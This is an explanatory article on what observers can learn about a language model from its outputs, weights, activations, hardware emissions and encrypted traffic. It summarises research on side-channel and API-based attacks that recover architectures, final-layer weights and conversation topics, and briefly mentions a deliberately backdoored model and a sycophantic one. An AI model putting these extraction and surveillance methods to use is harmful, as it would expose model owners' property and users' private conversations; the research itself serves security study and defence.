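# Recovering an AI system's internal processes from its outputs, code and activations

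## What happens inside a language model and what an observer can see

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers in stages, and whoever runs the model can record all of them. These numbers are hard to understand on their own, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to turn them into explanations a person can follow.

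Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a capable model answers eight. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, though a person would almost certainly think of a spider before answering. The model may similarly have formed an internal state representing spiders partway through the computation. Or training may have linked webs and legs directly to the number eight. The answer is the same either way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the first explanation. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern they had linked to "spider" with the one linked to "ant", the answer changed to 6. How much this proves depends on what a "pattern" inside a model is, and on which of several claims the evidence is meant to support.

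### Program, weights and activations

Somebody who asks to see a model's "code" might mean the program text, the weights or the activations.

Engineers write the program text, which is surprisingly short. *microgpt*, a February 2026 post by Karpathy, fits everything needed to train and run a small model of the ChatGPT type into 200 lines of Python. The lines cover reading the documents, the network itself, the training procedure and the loop that generates text, and Karpathy describes everything else as "just efficiency."

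Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Karpathy's miniature model has 4,192 of them, according to *microgpt demystifying llms*, while commercial models run the same core loop with hundreds of billions. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks new releases on his blog, gives 2.8 trillion weights for Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8 Max, which are among the largest models that anyone can download. A smaller Qwen model, with 397 billion weights, takes up 807 gigabytes.

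Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt.

An engineer can't find the spider by reading the program, because training changes only the weights. The 200 lines of code are complete before training begins, when the weights are random and the program prints gibberish. After training, the same lines print plausible text, so the code can't account for the difference. A reader who also had the training data could run the training procedure again, but would still have to work out what the resulting weights do.

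Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of research, compares a network's weights to a compiled program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). A compiled program consists of machine instructions that a computer executes and that people can barely read. The network's architecture corresponds to the machine that runs those instructions, and the activations correspond to the contents of its memory as it runs. In ordinary software, somebody first writes readable source code and then compiles it. Olah points out in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training goes straight from an objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. People often describe this by saying that language models are "grown, not built", a phrase that Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, repeats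 in its 2026 guide to the field.

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network directly, without any training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They then gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that Astra had written to play the arcade game Breakout, along with the rules of the game, and asked each model to translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested.

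That network was easy to read because it encoded a strategy Astra had already worked out. It used only 815 of the 20,486 available weights, and many of those were so large that the units behaved like on/off switches. A network that learns the game by trial and error uses nearly all of its weights, and a typical one has a size of about 0.08. Language models are also produced by training, and there is no written strategy to check them against.

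### From a sentence to the next word

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in full. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table of weights to get a list of numbers called the token's embedding. Each position in the text now has its own list, which the model keeps revising.

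The model revises these lists in layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block, and each part adds its result to the list. Attention computes how much to take from the current position and each earlier one, then adds the combined information to the list at the current position. This is how information about webs can reach the end of the spider prompt. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by one table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second table, and adds the result. Researchers call the running list at each position the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it without erasing what was there.

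After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the last position by one more table, the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

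A toy model makes this concrete. Its activations have two numbers each, and its vocabulary has three words. The unembedding matrix gives each word a row:

- cat: (1, 0)
- dog: (0, 1)
- fish: (−1, −1)

Suppose the residual stream at the last position ends up at (2, 1). To get a word's logit, multiply the two numbers by the two numbers in the word's row and add:

- cat: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
- dog: 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
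- fish: 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −3

Raising *e* to these powers gives about 7.389, 2.718 and 0.050, which add up to 10.157. Dividing each by the total gives a probability of 0.727 for cat, 0.268 for dog and 0.005 for fish. Real models also rescale their activations at several points, which the toy model leaves out.

The residual stream could have reached (2, 1) from a last-token embedding of (0, 1), with attention adding (1, 0) and the feed-forward block adding another (1, 0). Because these contributions are added together, each has its own separate effect on the logits. Ferrando and colleagues use this property to trace predictions back to the components responsible. Here, the embedding alone favoured dog over cat by 1 to 0, and the two later steps each raised the logit for cat by 1.

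But a different toy model could reach the same activation in one step, with attention adding (2, 0) and the feed-forward block adding nothing. It would then produce the same probabilities and the same word. As in the spider problem, two routes lead to the same answer, and an observer who sees only the end of the computation can't tell which one the model took.

Real models differ from the toy mostly in size. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses Gaperon, a model that is small by current standards, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Recording the stream once per layer for a thousand-token prompt produces about 131 million numbers.

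### What an observer may hold

Few people outside the company that trained a model see those numbers. Observers' access varies widely, and the table lists the levels from least to most.

| Access | What the observer holds | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware emissions | Physical side effects of the computation, such as power draw, radio noise or sound | A flicker in the power supply |
| Text | The prompt and the answer, sometimes with reasoning written out before it | "cat" |
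| Token probabilities | How likely the model made each possible next token | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 |
| Activations | The internal lists of numbers for one particular text | (2, 1), and the sums that led to it |
| Weights | Every number that training fixed | The three rows above, and the tables inside each layer |

An observer with the access in the bottom row can also get most of what is in the other rows. Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and architecture together fully specify what a network will do on any input. Anyone who has both can run the model on a text they choose and read the activations and probabilities. Hardware emissions are different because an eavesdropper might pick them up without seeing the text.

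Policy papers usually reduce this range to three levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines black-box access as querying a model and reading its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as probabilities or some activations, and white-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently. Its grey-box investigator is typically a business that uses somebody else's model and has the server logs, the instructions given to the model and the record of its actions, but no access to internals. Describing an audit as grey-box therefore leaves unclear whether anyone saw the model's activations.

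Most outsiders have only black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls typical of current third-party evaluations. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful models run on their owners' machines and return answers to queries, occasionally with a probability. Outsiders also have little time. Charnock and colleagues mention that two evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

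The table is not a scale of understanding with the weights at the top, and the toy model shows part of the reason. If we rotate the internal space by a quarter turn, the activation (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). If we rotate the word rows the same way, cat becomes (0, 1), dog (−1, 0) and fish (1, −1). The logits are still 2, 1 and −3, so no user could tell the difference. An observer who has only the activation therefore cannot know that a large first number means "cat", because that depends on the weights applied to it. Ferrando and colleagues give the general version of this argument for networks that only multiply and add. They also explain why it is weaker inside a feed-forward block, where the nonlinear function acts on each number separately and makes individual numbers more likely to mean something on their own.

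The weights leave nothing out, but they are very hard to read without running the model. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four small networks that had learned to play games. Both models named the right game 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights, so they were using information in the weights. Most of that information came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. A person can see much the same information in a simple heatmap of that layer.

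In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, without telling it what the images or categories were. The model's arithmetic was good. For a standard set of photographs, it worked out which outputs belonged together, and its grouping matched the split between vehicles and animals. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, the model still found the group in its new position, but it named the categories by the dataset's usual order, and every pair of categories it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a satellite image classifier that was 99.57% accurate for a classifier of animal photographs.

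These are quick studies of tiny networks. The Turing Institute team worked for three days, and Ahmed ran most conditions once. Still, one result from the original MIT work, which Ahmed summarises, suggests the same about language models. Astra could not identify which of two models was sycophantic (prone to flattering its users) from the weights alone, but it could when given the models' attention patterns, which exist only while a model is running. For the question about the spider, a record of the model running is probably more useful than a complete copy of the model.

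### Five claims about what a signal reveals

A researcher with such a record might say that the model "was thinking of a spider". That claim could mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the information is *present*. This means the signal differs depending on whether the fact holds, so someone with unlimited skill could in principle tell. Presence is easy to establish. If a model answers correctly, whatever it needed to do so was in its weights and the prompt.

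Information is *decodable* when an actual procedure recovers it more reliably than guessing, on examples that were not used to build the procedure. Decodability depends on the decoder, so a given decoder can miss information that is present. Goworek and colleagues trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra, reading only the weights, picked the tampered model out of a pair in all 10 runs but never found the keyword. Information about the keyword must be in the weights, since the model responds to it.

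The third claim is that the model *uses* the information. To test this, an observer changes the part of the activation that carries the fact, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. An observer who can only watch the model cannot run this test. Gurnee and colleagues found a case where they could decode the information but changing it had no effect on the behaviour. While Claude continued a Spanish passage, they could read the word "Spanish" from its activations, but when they replaced that pattern with the one for "French", Claude kept writing in fluent Spanish.

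These three claims do not quite build on one another, because a model can use information that a particular decoder cannot find. The same team observed the model breaking lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping some track of the line's length, but their method found no number in the activations.

A description of what a model is doing can be false even when it concerns the right part of the network. One network in the Turing Institute study had learned a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player hits a mole by choosing to do nothing. Astra recognised the game and identified the "do nothing" action as special, but described it as the action the player avoids. Researchers have had the same problem with language models. Alexander recounts that researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent God, but later saw such patterns respond to anything vaguely religious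 or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to unrelated text.

The last claim is that the description is the *only* one that fits, setting aside differences that don't matter, such as a change of wording. The toy model shows how a description can be exactly right and still fail this. Its activation (2, 1) is two parts cat and one part dog, since 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). It is also three parts cat, two parts dog and one part fish:

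3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (−1, −1) = (2, 1)

Both sums are correct, but only one includes fish. This can happen because the toy has three words and only two numbers. A real model also has far more words in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an activation can be split into word patterns in many different ways. They therefore allow only a few words at a time, usually no more than 25. In the toy, a preference for fewer words would select cat and dog and leave out fish. That rule seems sensible, but it doesn't come from the activation itself.

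## Listening to the hardware and turning signals into sound

A computer running a language model draws power, gives off faint radio waves and takes a measurable amount of time for each step. Security researchers call these side channels and have long used them to extract secret keys from encryption devices. An eavesdropper may not need access to the model to pick them up. People can also take numbers from inside a model and play them as sound. In both cases, getting a signal is much easier than working out what it means.

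### Why hardware leaks

A chip's transistors draw current when they switch, and different instructions need different amounts. The current in the power cable rises and falls with the work the chip is doing, and so does the magnetic field around the cable. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) measured this field in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* by holding a $3 sensor within a few millimetres of the power cable of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large neural networks. A GPU finishes one step of a network before it starts the next and idles briefly in between, so the recording showed a series of blocks separated by sharp drops. They trained software to label the blocks, and from the labels they reconstructed the network's architecture, meaning the number, order, type and size of its layers. This worked even on a network about a hundred layers deep.

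The signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers involved. A bigger batch of pictures changed the recording, but different pictures of the same size did not. The sensor could therefore pick up the architecture, but the team found no trace of the activations.

Timing also leaks information. A model takes longer to write a longer answer, and the speed of some processors depends slightly on how many of the numbers they multiply are zero.

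### From layers to weights

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) report the most exact results in *TPUXtract*, which targets Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks inside devices. They removed the circuit board's fan and heat sink and placed a probe over the chip. Across 18 image-processing networks, they recovered an average of 99.91% of the layer settings, such as the number of units in a layer. The mistakes were small. In one network with 308 settings, the only error was reading a layer of 965 units as having 963. The method needs about three hours of computing per layer and does not recover weights.

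The 99.91% figure leaves out the difficulty of working out which layers are connected. In many networks, a late layer combines the results of two earlier ones. The team built two small networks that differed only in whether they added the output of layer 4 to that of layer 1 or layer 3. The recordings looked the same, and more careful listening would not have distinguished them. The researchers could identify the connections by setting the weights of the earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, because the signal from the addition weakened only when the zeroed layer fed into it. Zeroing weights had no visible effect on the signal from layers that place two results side by side instead of adding them. In the accuracy tests, the team assumed that an attacker would guess the connections correctly.

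Other researchers have accepted some loss of accuracy to work from farther away. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, presented ModelSpy in February 2026. The system picks up radio waves from a GPU with equipment that fits in a backpack. On five consumer GPUs and 260 architectures it had not seen before, it labelled 97.6% of each recording with the right layer and got 94.0% of the settings right. The paper puts ModelSpy's range at six metres, but the team normally measured accuracy with the antenna one metre away. In a separate test on one GPU, layer accuracy was about 87% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. Walls had less effect, and layer accuracy was 96.1% from the next room through concrete.

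ModelSpy recovers only architecture, and its signal contains far too little data to reveal much more. After cleaning, a recording has 10,000 measurements per second and lasts 0.12 seconds on average, for a total of about 1,200 measurements. The residual-stream recording described earlier contains 131 million numbers.

An eavesdropper who wants a model's weights needs a signal that depends on their values, and so far that has meant working very close to the chip. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from image networks on Nvidia's Jetson devices, small computers with a built-in GPU. For each weight, they tried many possible values, predicted how the chip's emissions would vary over many known inputs if each value were right, and kept the value that best fit the recordings.

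In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended this to tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do much of the multiplication in language models. With a probe at the chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They could choose the inputs, which helped because setting most of them to zero isolates one weight at a time.

The same team then tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. Recordings from a distance differed depending on whether the input stayed fixed or varied, so the signal contained information about the text, but the researchers did not recover any text from it. They also tried to recover weights, using an antenna 100 centimetres from the GPU with a sheet of glass in between. They assumed they already knew seven weights and looked for the eighth, which left 5,106 possible values. After two million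 recordings, the true value ranked first in one of the three places they tried, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The paper describes exploiting this leak as "not yet practical".

Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies these attacks at Binghamton University, came to a similar view in April 2026 on Computer Architecture Today, a blog of the computing society ACM. He writes that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a model that has billions of weights. He suggests that attackers will instead aim for *functional equivalence*, a copy that gives the same outputs as the original on the inputs they care about. Coarse facts from the hardware, such as how many weights are zero, could help them train such a copy, and they can also recover some of a model's weights from its answers.

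A functional copy may be all that a thief wants, but it need not reach its answers by the same route as the original.

### Topics from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on a network can learn something about a chatbot's answers without going near the hardware. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as they write them, and encryption hides the words in each piece but not their length. If a service sends one word at a time, the encrypted packet for "Absolutely" is seven bytes longer than the one for "Yes".

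In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of these packets reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone. They scored the classifiers on how well they caught the target conversations while avoiding false alarms, with 100% being perfect. The best classifier reached at least 98% for 13 of the models, and the lowest score for any model was 71.2%.

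A real eavesdropper would be looking for something much rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work with one target among 10,000 other conversations. For 17 models, they project that an attacker could catch a fifth of the targets with no false alarms. Their data can't support so strong a claim. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900, by the usual 95% confidence bound. At that rate, an attacker would get 2.6 false alarms for every 10,000 conversations and an average of 0.2 correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading these projections conservatively.

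The choice of background questions also limits what the classifiers can be said to detect. Answers about money laundering probably have a recognisable structure, perhaps a firm yes followed by a list of laws, and answers about tax fraud might well have the same one. Random Quora questions rarely get such similar answers, so the test doesn't show whether the classifiers detected money laundering or something broader.

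McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or never replied. OpenAI's fix adds a random length of meaningless text to each piece of the answer, and Microsoft and Mistral did much the same. With the padding on, the score for one model hosted by Microsoft fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, because the timing still leaks information. Microsoft, where both researchers work, nevertheless considers the remaining risk no longer practical.

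That is more plausible than it sounds. An earlier attack on the same model scored 93.4%, but in the projection where one in 10,000 conversations is a target, only 2.3% of the conversations it flagged were about money laundering when it caught a tenth of the targets. An attack can score well on a test where targets are common and still be nearly useless for finding them where they are rare.

### Playing a model's numbers

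Sonification means turning data into sound. *Deep learning for music generation. Four approaches and their comparative evaluation* (2025) gives the example of the Geiger counter, which does this with radiation. Anyone who can record a model's activations can turn them into sound too.

The toy model from earlier had an activation of (2, 1). One simple way to turn this into sound is to play a tone for each number, starting at 200 hertz and adding 100 hertz for each unit, which gives tones at 400 and 300 hertz. These tones contain the same information as the numbers, so a listener with perfect pitch who knows the rule can recover (2, 1) exactly but still doesn't know that the first number favours "cat".

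The sound can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. The quarter turn described earlier changes no logit, but it makes the activation (−1, 2), which plays as 100 and 400 hertz under the same rule. Somebody comparing the two recordings might conclude that the models were representing different things.

Sonification works well when the listener already knows what a change in the sound means. For example, during training, a program computes a gradient for each layer, which indicates how to adjust that layer's weights. An engineer can give each layer a tone that rises with the size of its gradient. If the adjustments are too large and training becomes unstable, the pitch rises sharply, and the engineer hears the problem without watching a graph. A Geiger counter is useful for the same reason, since physicists had worked out what sets off the clicks before anyone relied on them.

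Vincent Herrmann's *Immersions*, a project he demonstrated in 2019, generates sounds that parts of a network respond to, rather than assigning notes to the network's activations. He trained the network on 200 hours of classical piano music to predict how a recording would continue. He then chose some of its units, started from silence, noise or a drum loop, and had a program keep altering the clip so that those units responded more strongly. Listeners can learn more about the units from the resulting sound than from an arbitrary tone.

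It still doesn't settle what the units detect. Many different sounds can excite the same unit, including some that differ from the original clip in ways no human can hear. To get distinct, audible results, Herrmann had the program shift the clip in time, change its pitch slightly and mask parts of it during the process. The resulting sound therefore depends on these choices as well as on the network. The art and design school HfG Karlsruhe describes a similar project, in which a network generates clips to fit a musical genre, and warns that the results may not sound like music. The network may recognise a genre by patterns that people don't notice.

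Herrmann showed, without using the generated sounds, that information about a piece's composer could be decoded from his network's outputs. He trained a simple classifier on the network's outputs for piano recordings by known composers. It identified the composer of new clips correctly 77% of the time, compared with 25% when he used the same kind of network trained on house music.

More recent work has treated sonification openly as art. *Noise through to twos and sevens* (2025), a piece from the University of Manchester's music department, turns a network's internal data during training into sound and images. The data gradually moves from noise towards order as the network learns, and the artist chose materials from glitch and drone music to suit that progression. An audience can hear that something is becoming more orderly, but they would need to test the network to learn what it has become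 able to do.

### What a listener would need

The eavesdroppers who recovered weights knew the inputs and could predict how each possible weight would affect the signal. Those who recovered layers or topics instead used labelled examples, recording networks whose layers they knew or conversations whose topics they had chosen, and learned which signals went with which layers or topics. These learned associations are less reliable when the hardware or software changes. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on one generation of GPUs and tested it on another, its layer accuracy averaged 70.5%. When they trained it on networks running in one popular software library and tested it on another library on the same hardware, accuracy fell from 97.1% to 66.9%.

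Labels are much harder to get for thoughts than for layers, because anyone can build a network and know what layers it has. To learn how the thought of a spider shows up in a GPU's radio noise, an eavesdropper would need recordings from moments when the model was representing a spider, and others that differed only in the animal. Labelling recordings by whether the prompt mentions spiders wouldn't be enough, since the classifier could learn to recognise the prompt. The labels would have to come from somebody who had read the model's activations and checked that the reading was right. If the model's weights are public, the eavesdropper could run a copy and make the labels from that, perhaps using newer methods that translate activations into sentences. If the weights are private, only the company could make the labels, and it would have little reason to listen to the hardware when it could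 read the activations directly.

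## What a model's answers reveal about its weights

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers, without access to the company's machines. An outsider could collect millions of answers to carefully chosen prompts and try to work out the model's weights from them. A theorem from 1994 suggests that this could succeed, because the outputs of one kind of neural network determine almost everything inside it. A philosophical argument from 1981, which is also correct, suggests the opposite, because two machines can give all the same answers and still work in completely different ways.

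### When outputs determine weights

Suppose a machine multiplies its input by a hidden number. If you put in 1 and get 6, the number is 6. Now suppose the machine multiplies its input by two hidden numbers. If you put in 1 and get 6, the numbers could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Trying other inputs won't show which, because every output depends only on the product of the two numbers, so only the product is identifiable.

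A hidden fact is *identifiable* from some evidence if any two candidates that would produce the same evidence also agree about the fact. Whether this holds depends on which candidates we allow, what evidence we have and which differences we choose to ignore. Even unlimited computing power can't make a fact identifiable, though an identifiable fact may still take centuries to compute.

In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, Fefferman (1994) proved identifiability for networks with any number of layers. Each unit in these networks multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a threshold, and passes half the total through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If two such networks give exactly the same output for every possible numerical input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and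 the same weights and thresholds, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output.

One of these is reordering the units within a layer, since the next layer adds up their contributions and a sum is the same in any order. The other is flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. For example, 2 × tanh(3x + 1) and −2 × tanh(−3x − 1) are equal for every x, so a unit could contribute either one to the next layer.

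Many modern networks instead use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Their weights can also be rescaled without changing the output. For example, 2 × ReLU(3x) equals 1 × ReLU(6x) for every x, so doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one cancel out. This fails with tanh, because 2 × tanh(0.5) is about 0.92 and tanh(1) is about 0.76.

The theorem also requires that no weight or threshold is zero, no two thresholds in a layer have the same size, and no two weights leaving the same unit are in a simple ratio. Weights picked at random satisfy these conditions. Without such conditions there are easy counterexamples. If two units have identical incoming weights and thresholds, they always hold the same value, and the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights.

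In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel sketch the proof, which extends the network's inputs to complex numbers. For real numbers, tanh(z/2) stays between −1 and 1, but it goes to infinity as z approaches πi, 3πi, 5πi and so on. A first-layer unit with weight 2 and threshold 1 has z = 2t + 1 for an input t, so its output goes to infinity at a row of points spaced π apart, all with real part −0.5. The spacing is always 2π divided by the size of the weight, so a spacing of π gives a weight of 2. The real part is minus the threshold divided by the weight, so a real part of −0.5 gives a threshold of 1. (A weight of −2 and a threshold of −1 would produce the same points, which is the sign flip again.) In deeper layers, infinitely many of these points cluster around each point from the layer before, so counting the levels of clustering gives the number of layers.

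Nobody can do this to a language model, which accepts only tokens and returns rounded numbers. The theorem doesn't cover attention either. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies attention, again assuming that the observer can feed in any numbers. It starts with a model that has a single attention head, meaning one copy of the attention mechanism. If the input has only one position, all the attention goes there, and the observer can work out one set of weights directly from the output. With two positions, the share of attention that goes to each follows an S-shaped curve that the observer can invert, so each query gives one simple equation about the remaining weights. A model whose activations have 64 numbers needs 64 queries with one position and 4,096 with two.

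Even then, the method recovers just the product of two of the model's weight tables, because the output depends on them only through that product. Real models run many heads in parallel, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that in general the weights are then no longer identifiable. For example, if two heads always attend to the same positions, only the sum of what they pass on affects the output. Extra assumptions about the heads can restore identifiability, but an outsider can't know whether a commercial model satisfies them.

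### Working backwards from probabilities

The last step of a language model is much easier to reverse, because before the softmax it only multiplies and adds. In the toy model, the activation (2, 1) led to probabilities of 0.727 for cat, 0.268 for dog and 0.005 for fish. Suppose an observer sees these probabilities and knows the unembedding matrix, but doesn't know the activation (*a*, *b*). The logits are then *a* for cat, *b* for dog and −*a* − *b* for fish.

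The softmax divides everything by the same total, which cancels when the observer divides one probability by another. The natural logarithm of the result is the difference between the two logits. Using the unrounded probabilities:

- cat and dog: *a* − *b* = 1
- cat and fish: 2*a* + *b* = 5

Adding the two equations gives 3*a* = 6, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. The observer has the exact activation.

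This fails if the observer doesn't know the unembedding matrix. The quarter turn described earlier changed the activation but not the logits, and stretching the activation can do the same. For example, doubling its first number gives (4, 1), and halving the first number in each word's row of the matrix keeps the logits the same. Without the matrix, an observer can recover the activation only up to a reversible linear change of coordinates.

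The observer can still find out how many numbers the activation has, which researchers call the model's hidden size. Written out by columns, the toy's unembedding matrix is (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and the logits are a mixture of the two:

2 × (1, 0, −1) + 1 × (0, 1, −1) = (2, 1, −3)

The logits for every prompt are a mixture of the same two columns, in amounts set by the activation's two numbers, so they always lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Likewise, if a larger model's activation has *d* numbers, its logits fill at most *d* dimensions, however many tokens there are.

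Now collect some answers. An activation of (2, 1) gives logits of (2, 1, −3), and (0, 1) gives (0, 1, −1). A third prompt with the activation (2, 2) gives (2, 2, −4), which is just the sum of the other two. The number of logit vectors in a collection that can't be built from the rest is its *rank*. As an observer adds varied prompts, the rank rises until it reaches the hidden size and then stops. (In the toy this works only with raw logits, since any three probabilities that add up to 1 contain just two free numbers. LLaMA 7B has 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so the problem doesn't arise.)

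In practice, no answer is an exact mixture of others because of rounding errors. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much the collected logits vary in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, it came at 757, and the team found that the model does use only about 757 dimensions.

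The same calculation recovers the unembedding matrix itself, up to the change of coordinates that no set of logits can settle.

### What researchers took from commercial models

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's programming interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these features to recover the logits for the whole vocabulary. In the toy example, adding 10 to the logit for fish would raise it from −3 to 7, making fish the most likely token. The log-ratio of fish to cat would then be 5, and subtracting the 10 gives the original difference of −5. Repeating this a few tokens at a time reveals every logit, up to a shared constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

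With OpenAI's permission, they tried the method on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The researchers also extracted the final layer of ada and babbage, then deleted their copies. Once they had lined up the coordinates, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random guess.

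Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because model sizes are usually powers of two and corrupted answers can only push the rank up. The guess is reasonable, but it relies on convention as well as measurement, and OpenAI withheld the number needed to check it.

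OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues would have preferred the attack to remain possible, because customers can use it to check what a company is serving. For example, if a model's logits change but still fill the same space, the company has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the final layer is different.

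The final layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 2% in LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover weights beyond it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses small examples to explain why. In one, a feed-forward block with 32 units works on activations of 64 numbers, but its inputs vary in only 8 of the 64 possible directions. The weights for the other 56 directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 in the block's first table, never affect the output, so an observer can't recover them from any number of answers. Khilar also added two units that cancel each other out, which changed the size of the block but left every output the same. Fefferman's conditions rule out such a pair, but a real network could contain something close to it.

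### What still leaks

Most models rescale each activation to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all the activations on a sphere. The unembedding matrix then stretches this sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. In principle, an observer who worked out the ellipse could narrow down the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation. No set of logits can determine which rotation it is, as the quarter-turn example showed.

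Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated the cost of finding the ellipse. The queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. By a rough extrapolation, the computation for a model with 70 billion weights would then take thousands of years. But checking whether an answer lies on a known ellipse is easy, so the ellipse works as a signature. When the researchers tested full sets of probabilities from four open models, the model that had produced them was always the best match by several orders of magnitude.

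That requires probabilities, and by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major company still providing them, and only for a few models. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, therefore asked what an observer could learn from only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. Seven tokens can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but a typical model with three-number activations can produce only 352 of them. For real vocabularies, the fraction is so small that a complete ranking is almost unique to one model. In a test on a small Pythia model, a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 made all the tested rankings impossible.

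Complete rankings also reveal the hidden size and a rough copy of the final layer. The copy is too inaccurate to reproduce the signature. The team also proved that building a different matrix with the same set of possible rankings is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. A company could show only the top few thousand tokens, which are enough to identify the model but too few to copy its weights.

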